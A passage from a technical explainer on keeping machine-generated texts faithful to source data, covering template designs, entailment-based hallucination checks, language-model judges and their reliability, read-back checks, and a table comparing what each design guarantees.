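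| Model | Alerts with the exact term and facts, using slots | The same, translating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 99% | 45% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 71% |

The smaller model's figures are for 120 alerts. The entry used a weaker form of the pattern, because the model still received the facts and code checked them afterwards. The measure also requires exact wording, so a correct translation with different wording would count as a failure. An official warning may need exact wording, but for a restaurant description, the free translations would probably score much better on a measure of faithfulness.

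Other entries show that models can miss passages they should select. In one entry, on anonymising court decisions, the 8-billion-parameter model found 76 per cent of the passages it should have found, and the larger model found 89 per cent. A missed passage could reveal someone's name, and fixed rules for handling the chosen passages would not prevent that.

### Checking free text afterwards

If the model has to write whole sentences itself, an operator can check each one before publishing it. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used a network that estimates whether one text follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. They did not train it on restaurant descriptions or encyclopaedic facts.

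Their example is a record that describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." A simple template first turns each fact into a sentence, and the network then makes three comparisons:

| Starting text | Does this follow from it? | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated text | "Blue Spice is a pub." | 0.04 | Omission |
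| The generated text | "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." | 0.97 | Correct |
| Both facts | The generated text | 0.11 | Hallucination |

The operator can find which facts are missing by checking whether the text supports each one. Checking whether the facts support the text detects what the model has added, but this gives only one result for the whole text and doesn't identify which words are wrong.

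For 93 per cent of restaurant descriptions from the E2E competition, the check agreed with a handwritten script on whether the text was correct. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers in a little over three quarters of cases. Dušek and Kasner looked at 100 disagreements from each dataset and found the check was right in 45 of those from E2E and 42 of those from WebNLG, so its real accuracy is probably higher.

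Some other mistakes came from the templates that produce the check's input. The template for nationality was "[subject] was [nationality]", which works for "French" but not for "United States". The check also tended to reject "cheap" as a description of a price below £20. So even a check on free text can depend on a few templates that someone should read.

A small rate of missed errors can leave many false texts on a large site. On outputs from one neural system, with experts' labels as the standard, the check found about 95 per cent of the faulty texts. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 2 per cent of the correct ones. Applied to 100,000 listings, those rates would give:

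| Faulty texts before the check | Faulty texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Faulty texts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,750 | 1,900 | 250 |
| 600 (0.6%) | 570 | 1,988 | 30 |

With the better model, most alarms are false, so reviewers may start to dismiss flagged texts too quickly. An operator could avoid this review by replacing every flagged text with one from a plain, reviewed template. Some good prose would be lost, but nothing unread would get through at that stage. The 250 or 30 missed errors would still reach the public.

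Later checkers give more detail. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* introduced HaluMap in 2025, which also uses an entailment network and needs no extra training. HaluMap maps which parts of the source support or contradict the output, and adjusts the results by comparing parts of the text with one another. The paper reports a gain of five percentage points over other training-free methods.

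Other recent work trains language models to find errors. The error types in *HAD* (2025) include omissions, unsupported additions and contradictions within a text. *SOPO* (2026) is about marking the exact words that a record doesn't support. The model receives a structured record and an article based on it, with instructions to reason step by step and then list the unsupported passages. This list saves a reviewer time, but the model isn't instructed to look for missing facts, so an operator who cares about omissions needs another check.

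General-purpose models can also check texts, but their reliability varies. On the 108 texts that Kochelka and colleagues kept out of the tuning, Claude Opus 5 gave the same faithfulness score as the person for 70 per cent, Kimi K3 for 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro for only 48 per cent. The sample deliberately included many difficult texts, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher.

The scores also varied between identical runs. When Kochelka and colleagues ran Kimi K3 a second time on 540 texts with the same instructions, 8.9 per cent of its scores changed. For DeepSeek the figure was 11.1 per cent. A listing could therefore fail the check on one run and pass it on the next, and the operator could explain the difference only by saying that the judge's output varies.

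Implications are even harder to check. Onderková and Dušek note in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that trained metrics and language-model judges have limited reliability, especially for inferences. A sentence such as "despite its cheap prices, Aromi is family friendly" could pass because both facts are in the record, even though "despite" implies a conflict between them.

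Having a second reader, also a language model, extract the facts from the finished text makes a check stricter. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "Read-Back Check". The second reader doesn't receive the original facts, and fixed rules compare what it found with what the text should say. In one hackathon entry, a second reader with 70 billion parameters reduced the number of instructions with a changed meaning from about 96 to about 4 out of 2,078 (4.6 to 0.2 per cent). Handschuh and colleagues advise using a different model or different instructions for the second reader, because otherwise it may repeat the first one's misreading.

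They also warn about "decorative" checks, whose results a system records but never acts on. An operator has to decide beforehand what happens if a text fails or the checker doesn't respond. The check protects nobody if the system publishes the text in either case.

### What people read in each design

The guarantees in the table assume that the reader overlooks nothing and that no other software changes the text afterwards.

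| Design | What a person reads | What is guaranteed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed template list | Every template and the definitions of its fields | The fixed words add no facts to the record | Wrong data, unsuitable values, omissions, and which template the selector picks |
| A rule for each combination of facts | Any single rule, but not all 113,000 | The wording of the rules that someone has read, and which rule applies | Faults in unread rules, and sentences that don't fit together |
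| One program for each subject area | About 168 lines of code, plus test outputs | A programmer can trace the wording to the code | False statements from untested combinations of facts, and data in unexpected formats |
| Model picks passages | The source, before or after the system splits it | The answer quotes the source exactly | Irrelevant or missing passages |
| Model writes around a placeholder | The rules that insert the value, but not the finished sentence | The value matches the database | What the surrounding words claim about the value |
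| Free writing with a later check | A sample of the texts, and perhaps those that the check flags | Nothing about any single text, only an estimated error rate on similar records | Errors that the check misses, and correct texts that it rejects |
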